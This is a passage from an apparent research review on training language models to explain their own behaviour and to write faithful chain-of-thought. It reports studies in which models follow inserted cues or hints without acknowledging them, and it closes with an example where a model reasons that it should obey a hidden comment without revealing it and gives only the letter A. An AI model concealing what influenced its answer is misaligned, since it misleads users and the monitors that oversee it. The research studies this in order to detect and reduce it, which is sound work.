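Suppose a model gives *negative* a probability of 0.92 on the kettle review. The table uses invented probabilities to show the effect of replacing four of the review's words.

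| Word replaced | Probability of *negative* | Influence |
|---|---|---|
| but | 0.55 | 0.37 |
| off | 0.74 | 0.18 |
| handle | 0.80 | 0.12 |
| lovely | 0.95 | −0.03 |

The label is "but", which an annotator would be unlikely to choose as the reason.

Doi and colleagues trained the models to explain in three styles: naming the most important word, rewriting the text with that word blanked out, or changing one word so that the model gives a different answer. In each case the model had already given its answer, so this is predict-then-explain training.

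To test an explanation, they edited the input accordingly and ran the model again in a new session, and the explanation passed if the answer changed. The test is strict. In the example, removing "but" leaves *negative* at 0.55, so the answer stays the same and the explanation fails even though it names the most influential word. In a sample of 1,000 tweets, the smaller model's training labels passed only 34.2% of the time. With only two possible answers, this is about the best that naming one word can achieve, because if removing any single word flips the answer, removing the most influential one will.

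The table gives the share of explanations that passed when the models named a word.

| Model | Training | Tweets | SNLI | Headlines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion parameters | None | 12.0% | 19.9% | 24.8% |
| | End-task labels | 12.6% | 16.1% | 12.7% |
| | Explanations | 30.0% | 45.7% | 19.9% |
| 13 billion parameters | None | 14.0% | 17.7% | 18.5% |
| | End-task labels | 14.1% | 18.2% | 9.9% |
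| | Explanations | 25.5% | 29.9% | 28.1% |

On tweets, the smaller model came close to the limit set by its labels. Across all three styles, explanation training raised the score in 15 of 18 combinations of model, task and style. The exceptions were the smaller model when it named words in headlines, and the larger model on SNLI when it blanked out a word (31.7% to 30.6%) or changed one (24.3% to 19.2%).

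The two declines on SNLI may not be real. Doi and colleagues counted only explanations that followed the instructions. Before training, only 685 and 536 of about 5,000 did, while nearly all did afterwards, so the scores before and after training come from largely different texts. The same problem affects many of the gains in these two styles. When the task was to name a word, most explanations followed the instructions both before and after training.

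Training also changed the models' answers. After the smaller model learned to name words, its accuracy on headlines fell from 75.0% to 53.2%, although Doi and colleagues report no significant drop. This could affect the scores because the test depends on how easily a model's answers flip. Training on end-task labels roughly halved the scores for headlines, probably because it made the models more certain. A model that became less certain could pass more often whichever word it named, so the gains should be compared with results for randomly chosen words.

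Some of the improvement carried over to new tasks. When the larger model learned to name words in tweets, its score rose by 7.2 points on SNLI and 4.4 on headlines. Training in the other two styles did not transfer reliably between tasks. Learning to name words in tweets also helped the model blank out or change them, which is harder to explain as copying a format. But the result for blanking out is based on only 175 usable explanations.

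Another problem is that the labels and the test mostly rely on the same edit. A high score shows that the model has learned to predict the effect of replacing a word with the placeholder. If a model treated the placeholder as a censored swear word, for example, that quirk would affect the labels, and predicting its effect would count as success in the test. Replacing the word with a different word avoids part of this problem because the edited text contains no placeholder.

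### Describing what happens inside a model

Li, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, extended the approach to a model's internal activations, the numbers it computes for each token at each of its layers. They trained models to answer three kinds of question:

- **What does an internal feature respond to?** A feature is a pattern in the activations that is strong for some inputs and weak for others. If it is strong for "Tokyo", "NYC" and "Paris", a good description might be "city names". The model receives the pattern itself in place of a word. The labels came from Neuronpedia, a public database of automatically written descriptions.
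- **What changes when researchers replace an activation?** They run the model on "Paris is the capital of" but copy in activations from "Rome is the capital of". The trained model must predict whether the output will change and what it will be.
- **What changes when researchers remove part of the input?** The input is a multiple-choice question with a hint such as "The answer is B". The trained model must predict the answer without the hint and say whether it is different.

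The table compares models trained to explain themselves with models trained to explain each other. For features, a language model scores how well the description matches the label, out of 100. For the other questions, the score is the percentage of exactly correct predictions.

| Question | Model explained | Explained by itself | Explained by the other model | By itself, untrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
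| Features | Llama-3.1-8B | 76.2 | 70.3 | 40.1 |
| Replaced activations | Qwen3-8B | 64.0 | 54.1 | 5.0 |
| Replaced activations | Llama-3.1-8B | 48.6 | 41.7 | 3.2 |
| Removed hints | Qwen3-8B | 83.4 | 58.1 | 8.9 |
| Removed hints | Llama-3.1-8B | 63.8 | 56.7 | 8.1 |

Training made a large difference. The untrained Qwen model predicted a change for only 8.6% of the hint questions, although the answer changed for about half. For features, Li and colleagues also tried copying the description of the most similar feature in the training data. This nearest-neighbour method scored 58.5, so the trained model had learned more than how to look up a similar case.

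The Llama model also needed few examples. With 0.8% of the training features, it reached 71% of its final score on new features by one measure and 80% by the other. Qwen, trained on the same share of Llama's features, reached only 35% and 24% of its final score, which was also lower than Llama's.

### Errors in the labels

A computed label can still be wrong. Li and colleagues examined 100 feature descriptions with the lowest rating, and only about 27% were plain mistakes by the trained model. In 43.5% of cases the label was vague or incorrect, and in 11% the rating was wrong. The remaining features were active too rarely to give much basis for a description. One feature responded to phrases such as "rather than" and "not". Its label mentioned technical terms about computation, but the trained model correctly described it as responding to comparisons and contrasts.

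A model can therefore become more accurate than its labels. Li and colleagues also scored descriptions by how well another model could use them to predict where a feature would be active. The trained model's descriptions scored 45.1, and the labels scored 43.3. Such an improvement is plausible if many of the labels' errors are random, because training averages them out.

If a labelling method makes the same error every time, training on more examples won't average it out. The model will only learn the method's definition of influence more precisely. Doi and colleagues' labels always name one word, even when two words matter only in combination. The hint labels, like CREDIT's, miss any influence that didn't change the answer. If the model would have answered B without the hint, the label records no change, even if the model copied B from the hint.

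### Preferences and unexpected behaviour

Removing a word or a hint shows only part of how a model weighs several factors in a decision. *Self-Interpretability* (Plunkett, Reddy et al., 2025) therefore trained GPT-4o to choose on behalf of 100 characters, each with its own type of decision. Macbeth, for instance, always chose between condos that differed in five attributes, such as size and ceiling height. Each attribute had a weight drawn at random from −100 to 100. The training data included 50 choices per character that followed these weights, but not the weights themselves.

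They used GPT-4o's new choices to estimate the weights behind them, then asked it in separate sessions to state those weights. The stated and estimated weights had a correlation of 0.54. The weights stated by the original GPT-4o, which had never seen the choices, had a correlation of only 0.10 with the same estimates, so general knowledge can't explain the result. Training on the correct weights for half of the characters raised the correlation for the other half to 0.74.

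For the labels in this second round, Plunkett and colleagues deliberately used the weights they had chosen rather than the slightly different ones GPT-4o had learned. The differences probably reflected common sense, such as a preference for larger condos, and the researchers did not want to train the model to report that.

The training also helped with new characters whose preferences nobody had trained into the model, raising the correlation from 0.46 to 0.71. This result is more useful, since developers mostly want to know about preferences they did not choose. It is also weaker evidence of self-knowledge, because a model can partly guess these weights from what people usually want. Plunkett and colleagues did not test whether GPT-4o was examining its own processes or had only acquired a tendency to report the weights.

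*Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) collected labels for a much wider range of behaviour. An investigator, typically Claude Opus 4.6, reads a model's responses to real user requests, picks out something unexpected and tests possible causes by editing the request. In one case, Gemma-3-27B misstated the range of numbers that a short program could produce in 26 of 30 responses. The mistake appeared in only 1 of 30 after the investigator renamed the program's parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", so the original names had apparently misled the model.

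Each experiment gives a yes-or-no question about whether an edit would change the behaviour. The label is *yes* if the edit changed how often the behaviour occurred by at least 50 percentage points and *no* if it changed it by at most 15. The labels therefore don't depend on the investigator's opinion. A complete investigation costs about $1–2 with Opus and can cost less than a tenth of that with other investigators.

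Karvonen and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on about 37,000 of these questions about itself, and a Qwen model with 397 billion parameters on about 40,000. Both improved on new requests, on conversations from an automated safety-testing tool and on questions about hints, which were not in the training data. On the new requests and the safety-test conversations, though, Claude Opus 4.8 read the same conversations and, without any such training, predicted the models' behavior about as well as they did themselves.

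Training on the investigator's full written explanations worked less well. The larger model got better at saying whether a hint had affected its answer (from 59% to 68%), but the smaller one did not. On new behaviours, the explanations helped weak models predict what the trained model would do, but misled strong ones with specific claims that were often false. Such models had learned to write a convincing report of an experiment that nobody had run. (The next section covers training that rewards explanations for helping others predict the model.)

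### Privileged access

Li and colleagues propose that models have privileged access to their own computations, meaning that a model trained to explain itself does so more accurately than another model trained to explain it. If this is wrong, developers could use a separate model for the explanations without losing accuracy.

The usual test comes from *Looking Inward* (Binder, Chua and colleagues, 2024), which asked models about properties of answers they had not yet written, such as the second character. It trained Llama 3.1 70B on correct replies about itself, then trained GPT-4o on the same number of replies about Llama. On new tasks, Llama was right about itself 48.5% of the time, while GPT-4o was right about Llama 31.8% of the time, although GPT-4o was the stronger model. With the roles reversed, GPT-4o scored 49.4% and Llama 36.6%. However, Llama had no advantage in predicting whether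 hints or follow-up questions would sway it (74.5%, against 76.5% for GPT-4o). Models also failed to predict properties of long outputs, such as the sentiment of a film review they would write.

*Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025) points out that an advantage like this could come from differences between the two models, such as their training data, rather than from introspection. Li and colleagues' results on features support this concern, because they also trained close relatives of the model being explained:

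| Model trained to explain Llama-3.1-8B | Similarity of its activations | Score on new features | Score on whole activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | – | 76.2 | 49.7 |
| Llama-3-8B | 96.6% | 77.0 | 49.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 85.3% | 77.1 | 46.9 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 21.5% | 74.1 | 33.8 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.1% | 70.3 | 21.1 |

On new features, the two closest relatives did as well as the model itself. In the last column, which covers complete activations instead of single features, scores fall as similarity falls. The 70-billion-parameter model also used a layer that researchers had trained in advance to translate the smaller model's activations into its format. Without this advance training, it scored only 63.9 and 12.6.

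When Gemma-2-9B was the model to be explained, its instruction-tuned version scored 57.1 and Gemma-2-9B itself scored 43.5. Being the same model evidently matters less than having similar activations and being good at writing descriptions. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) similarly objects that a model's advantage in explaining itself need not involve introspection in the psychological sense, because a model naturally works with its own activations, while any other model has to learn to translate them.

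On the hint questions, Li and colleagues compared only Qwen and Llama, so a closely related model might do as well there too. The advantage could also arise because a copy of Qwen can compute what it would answer without the hint and report that. The original will usually give the same answer because the two networks are nearly identical. This possible mechanism, which Binder and colleagues call self-simulation, would make the prediction accurate without giving the model any information about *why* the hint mattered.

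Karvonen and colleagues repeated the test with the same two models, using their own broader set of questions, and found no advantage for either. They aren't sure why. Privileged access may be fragile, or it may need more training data when the questions are so varied. Another possibility is that privileged access depends on self-simulation, and most of their questions concern long responses, which a model can't work out in full before giving a one-word reply.

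There is also evidence that models have privileged access without special training. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, a model's own explanations helped observers predict its behaviour more than explanations by models from other families did, even when those models were stronger. These mixed results fit the conclusion of *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, that privileged access is possible for certain tasks in favourable conditions but is neither universal nor reliable.

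### When training makes the labels outdated

In Li and colleagues' experiments, the explainer is a fine-tuned copy of the model being explained, which stays fixed. The copy therefore learns to explain the original model. If developers then release the copy, users will assume its explanations describe the copy, whose behaviour may have changed during fine-tuning. Such changes can be large, as shown by the drop in accuracy on headlines in Doi and colleagues' experiments.

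In *Introspective Coupling*, Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026) found that a model's explanations can keep up with changes in its behaviour during training. They trained Qwen3-8B to predict the effect of removing hints from exam questions, instructions from Reddit posts about personal disputes, or a description of the user from requests that the model might refuse. A second term in the loss penalised the model for answering differently from the original. Its behaviour still changed somewhat, which made some of the original labels wrong. In those cases, its explanations matched its new behaviour 79% of the time for hints, 82% for disputes and 63% for refusals, even though nothing in the training data described that behaviour.

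Without the second term, the model's behaviour changed more, and the explanations matched the original model better than the new one. The labels apparently have to stay roughly right during training. When Guo and colleagues corrupted some of them, the model still learned to explain its current behaviour when at least 70% of the labels were correct, but not when only 60% were.

A model can also learn to explain itself from labels that describe a different model. Guo and colleagues trained Qwen on labels that described Llama, which matched Qwen's own labels on only 53% of the questions. Qwen's explanations still described Qwen better than they described Llama, though their accuracy was 69%, compared with 88% when it trained on its own labels. Self-simulation would account for this, because a model that works out its answer without the hint and reports it will report the new answer once its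 behaviour changes.

Guo and colleagues also looked for a link between the model's answer and its explanation inside the network. They copied activations from one question into another and measured the effect on both. The two effects correlated at 0.89, compared with 0.53 for the model trained without the second term. This suggests that the explanation depends on some of the same computation as the answer, which is more direct evidence of faithfulness than most learned explanations have.

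The evidence so far covers only narrow tasks, since each model learned to predict the effect of one kind of edit. The method also needs behaviour that varies. Safety training makes many models refuse nearly all harmful requests, whoever is asking. The label for these requests is almost always "would not change", so a model can usually be right by giving the same explanation every time.

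## Rewarding reasoning that lets others predict the model

A model that can predict whether a particular edit would change its answer helps only users who think to ask about that edit. It would be more useful if the reasoning a model writes before each answer already mentioned whatever affected the answer. Hase and Potts (2026), in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, train models to do this. They give a model a question and a changed version of it. A second model, the simulator, uses the reasoning for the first question to predict the model's answer to the second. Reasoning that allows a correct prediction counts as faithful. The model rewrites reasoning that doesn't, and the results become training data.

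### Influences missing from written reasoning

In 2023, Turpin and colleagues biased prompts, for example by reordering the answer choices. According to *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026), GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 often picked the answer the bias favoured, even when it was wrong, and argued for it in detail without ever mentioning the reordering. Accuracy fell by as much as 36%.

Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) tested newer models that reason at length before answering. They inserted cues (hints about which answer to give) and looked at cases where a cue had changed the answer. Young (2026) reports in *Lie to Me* that Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned the cue in 25% of those cases and DeepSeek-R1's in 39%.

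Young ran a similar test on 12 open models, with cues that always pointed to a wrong answer. The reasoning acknowledged influential cues between 39.7% and 89.9% of the time, depending on the model. For gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI model that Hase and Potts also used, the figure was 84.9% overall but only 16.7% when the cue was a claim that the model had chosen the same answer in an earlier conversation.

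These rates vary with the method and with how the cue is presented. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% in Young's test, perhaps because the cues were more explicit, and a second way of grading the reasoning raised the average across all models from 69.7% to 82.6%. In *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues* (2026), all 15 models were less likely to state that they were following a user's preference if the prompt only implied it, or if it came through a software tool instead of the user's message.

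### How the training works

In Hase and Potts's main experiments, the first question contains a cue and the changed question is the same one without it. Each round of training has four steps:

1. The model answers both questions, writing its reasoning before each answer.
2. The simulator sees both questions, along with the model's reasoning and answer for the first. It predicts the model's answer to the second.
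3. If the prediction is wrong, an untrained copy of the model rewrites the reasoning, knowing both answers. It must keep the original answer, and it gets up to ten attempts to write something from which the simulator predicts correctly.
4. The model trains to make the faithful reasoning more likely and the unfaithful reasoning less likely.

One of their examples is a legal question about a man who can't pay for dinner. He sets fire to waste paper in the restaurant's toilets as a distraction, and the fire chars the ceiling. The model has to choose why he is guilty of arson: (A) he was trying to commit an unlawful act, or (B) he was reckless about damaging the restaurant. Qwen3-235B, a large open model, chose A. When the prompt added that the Stanford professor Robert Sapolsky thinks the answer is B, it chose B.

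Before training, the model's reasoning mentioned that Sapolsky works in neuroscience and then gave legal reasons for B, so a reader would expect the model to choose B even without the professor. After training, the reasoning gave reasons for A, then included a statement that the model would defer to Sapolsky and change its answer to B. The simulator could therefore predict that the model would choose A without the cue.

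A model can't succeed by attributing every answer to the cue, because faithful reasoning doesn't credit the professor's opinion when it made no difference. Suppose the model chooses A whether or not the prompt mentions Sapolsky. Under the rewriting instructions, its reasoning should argue for A, state that the professor's suggestion had no influence, and then give the answer A. If the model would choose B in both cases, the reasoning should argue for B without crediting the professor.

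The method rewards an accurate account of the model's deference, not independence. After training, Qwen3-235B still gave the professor's answer.

### The objective

Let $x$ be the first question, $r$ the model's reasoning and $y$ its answer. Let $x'$ be the changed question, $y'$ the model's answer to it, and $g$ the simulator's prediction. The reasoning counts as faithful if

$$g(x, r, y, x') = y'$$

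If $r^+$ is faithful reasoning and $r^-$ is unfaithful reasoning for the same question, with answers $y^+$ and $y^-$, training minimises

$$L = -R \log p(r^+, y^+ \mid x) \;-\; \lambda R \log\big(1 - p(r^-, y^- \mid x) + \epsilon\big)$$

The first term falls as the model gives more probability to the faithful version, and the second term falls as the model gives less to the unfaithful version. Hase and Potts set λ to 0.4. The small constant ε keeps the logarithm stable.

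To set the weight $R$, a second simulator makes the same prediction from the model's answer alone. If adding the reasoning changes whether the prediction is correct, the example gets a weight of 5. Reasoning usually helps only when a cue has changed the answer, so weighting these examples more heavily also teaches the model to follow cues. Hase and Potts chose 5 because it kept the rate of cue-following roughly constant in large models, while higher values could increase it.

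### Measuring detection

The training cues changed gpt-oss-120b's answer on 35% of questions from MMLU, a collection of exam questions. A simulator that always predicted "no change" would therefore be right about 65% of the time without detecting any influence. Hase and Potts use a balanced measure instead, the G-mean:

$$\text{G-mean} = \sqrt{\text{TPR} \times (1 - \text{FPR})}$$

TPR, the true positive rate, is the share of influenced answers that the simulator identifies. FPR, the false positive rate, is the share of uninfluenced answers that it wrongly attributes to the cue. If the simulator identifies 80 of 100 influenced answers and wrongly flags 10 of 200 others, the G-mean is √(0.80 × 0.95), or 0.87. A simulator that always predicts "no change" scores zero because its TPR is zero.

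Chance could also make an answer look influenced. *From Plausible to Actionable* warns against treating single runs as definitive evidence about faithfulness, because a model's answer to the same question can change between runs. For gpt-oss-120b, two runs on the same MMLU question without a cue disagreed only 4% of the time, so most of the 35% was a real effect of the cue.

### Results with inserted cues

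Training raised gpt-oss-120b's G-mean by about 35 points on MMLU and by 31 to 48 points on four other datasets, which cover sentence inference, ethics and law. The simulator given only the answers did no better than before, so the gain came from the reasoning. The model's own accuracy on the questions usually changed by at most one or two points.

The starting scores may have been unusually low. In the prompt they print for the gpt-oss models, Hase and Potts ask for an immediate answer, without reasoning through the question, and some of the models' reasoning before training does little more than name an answer. This may be one reason Young found so much more acknowledgement in the same model. The prompt can't account for the whole gain from training, because Qwen3-235B was asked to reason and its G-mean on MMLU still rose from 34% to 72%.

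Prompting for faithful reasoning worked less well than training. The best of four prompts for Qwen3-235B, which described the simulator test in detail, raised the G-mean by 11 points, while training raised it by 36. Instructions barely affect how gpt-oss-120b reasons, so Hase and Potts varied its reasoning-effort setting instead. This made little difference, and training beat the best setting by 35 points.

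They also tried reinforcement learning without rewriting. The model wrote eight versions of its reasoning for each question, and training favoured those that led to correct predictions.

| | With rewriting | Reinforcement learning only |
|---|---|---|
| Time to reach a G-mean of 78% | 2 hours | more than 10 hours |
| G-mean on cues not used in training | 81% | about 67% |
| Average length of reasoning (137 words before training) | 133 words | 187 words |

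Reinforcement learning depends on the model mentioning a cue by itself, while rewriting can add the missing statement immediately. Nearly every rewrite succeeded for inserted cues.

The gains also carried over to new subjects. After training on MMLU questions with cues, the smaller gpt-oss-20b improved by 28 to 47 points on school science, medical exams and everyday ethics.

### General changes to a question

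A cue is an artificial kind of influence, so Hase and Potts also trained models on more general changes to questions. A language model wrote a related question for each original, such as which organisms return last after a forest fire instead of which return first. They kept only the related questions that the simulator and the model being trained answered differently, so the simulator couldn't predict the model's answer by giving its own.

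Here training improved the simulator's accuracy by only about 2 points, and not all of that came from better reasoning. The advantage of reading the reasoning over seeing only the answer grew from 1.5 to 2.4 points on SNLI and from 1.5 to 3 on one ethics dataset. On a second ethics dataset and the law questions, accuracy rose because the model's answers had become easier to predict, with or without the reasoning. Accuracy did not improve on MMLU. Karvonen and colleagues say the contrast between 35 points with hints and 2 here suggests that strong results with hints may overstate how well such methods work in general.

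Another experiment suggests a reason for the difference. Hase and Potts moved the cue from the first question to the changed one, so the model had to describe in advance how it would respond to a cue it hadn't seen. Its reasoning covered one of the training cues, chosen more or less at random, which didn't help if the changed question contained a different one. A general change poses a similar problem, because the first question doesn't show which of the model's many reasons the simulator will need.

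### Cues against an answer, and the two-option limit

Training also largely failed for cues against an answer, such as a comment marking an option as incorrect. When Hase and Potts tested this on Qwen3-235B, its G-mean rose only from 53% to 57%, although these cues changed its answers nearly as often as cues in favour of an answer did (18% versus 22%). Unfamiliarity with the cues wasn't the cause, because the same four appeared in training and in testing, and the model learned the training examples perfectly. Hase and Potts connect the failure to language models' known trouble with negation, but did not test this explanation.

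Every question in these experiments had two options, one correct and one incorrect. This makes the simulator's task with cues much easier, because if the reasoning shows that the cue changed the answer, the model must have chosen the other option without it. With four options, the reasoning would also have to show which of the remaining three the model would have chosen. The trained model's reasoning about arson names the alternative, but these experiments can't show how reliable such statements would be with more options.

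### Whether predictability is enough

Researchers can check predictions of a model's behavior, even though they can't observe its true reasons directly. *Do Models Explain Themselves?* (2023), which introduced this kind of test for free-text explanations, adds that people read explanations to form a picture of how a model behaves. Testing on a changed question also avoids the kind of label leakage that inflated simulatability scores on e-SNLI.

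In a summary of their paper *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, Mayne, Kang and colleagues argue for using ordinary changed questions instead of cues, because recent leading models mostly ignore the standard cues and so give few influenced answers to study. Anthropic dropped its cue test for Claude Sonnet 4.5 for this reason.

However, reasoning can predict behaviour without describing the process behind it. In the arson example, the rewriting instructions require an argument for A followed by a change of mind, but there is no evidence that the original model ever favoured A when the prompt included the professor's opinion. The opinion may have led it to favour B from the start. In that case, "Without the professor, I would choose A" would be true, but the described change of mind would not have happened.

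Training could make the invented account true. The trained model writes its argument for A before it answers, so it may now actually work out A and then defer. Hase and Potts did not test this. Researchers could do so by altering the written reasoning to see whether the answer changes, or by looking for shared computation inside the network, as Guo and colleagues did for answers and explanations.

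Some evidence suggests that much of an explanation's predictive value has little to do with the model's own process. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* found that models' own explanations had only a small advantage over explanations by other models. For the GPT-5 family, the models' own explanations closed 35.9% of the gap between an observer's accuracy and perfect prediction, while explanations by models from other families that had given the same answers closed 31.7%. The difference was between 1.7 and 4.3 percentage points in all five families tested. The other models had no access to the original model's processing, so most of the benefit must come from information that any capable model could supply, such as which symptoms usually matter in a diagnosis.

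Some explanations also mislead, even when explanations improve predictions on average. Depending on the model, about 5% to 15% of explanations led all five observers to the wrong prediction. GPT-5.2, for example, had to decide whether a car should continue straight and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. It chose to continue, citing the principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve.

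The simulator can distort the score too. In *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) had language models predict the outputs of text classifiers. On several datasets, these simulators were right more than 70% of the time given only the task and the class names, although the classifier was wrong on half of the test examples. When the researchers replaced the class names with codes, the best "explanation" only revealed which class each code stood for, without describing how the classifier worked.

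Hase and Potts guard against the first problem by comparing each result with that of a simulator that isn't given the reasoning. The second is harder to avoid because their rewritten reasoning often states what the model would answer without the cue. That is useful but, as with self-simulation, it doesn't explain why the cue mattered.

Reasoning can also fail a cue test without being false. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that a written explanation compresses the process behind an answer and can't include every influence, so leaving out a cue may make it incomplete rather than unfaithful. This is a fair objection to treating every omission as a misrepresentation, but it matters less when the cue decided the answer, because that is the influence a reader most needs to know about.

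A model can also become more predictable by changing its behaviour instead of its explanations, as happened on the second ethics dataset and the law questions. This can also happen with *Self-CTRL* (2026), a reinforcement learning method that rewards consistency between a model's general statements about itself and its actions. For example, a model that says it refuses requests involving discrimination should refuse a specific request of that kind. Developers may welcome either change, but only better explanations help them understand the behaviour the model already had.

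To detect whether a cue changed an answer, a monitor that can read the reasoning mostly needs a correct prediction. But users often see only the answer. In Young's tests, keywords related to the cue appeared in 93.0% of gpt-oss-120b's reasoning but in none of its final answers. One of Hase and Potts's examples shows the same gap between reasoning and answer even after training. A comment in the prompt marked the wrong answer to a physics question as correct and said not to show the comment. The trained model wrote in its reasoning that the marked answer seemed physically wrong but that it should follow the comment without revealing it, and then gave only the letter A as its final answer.
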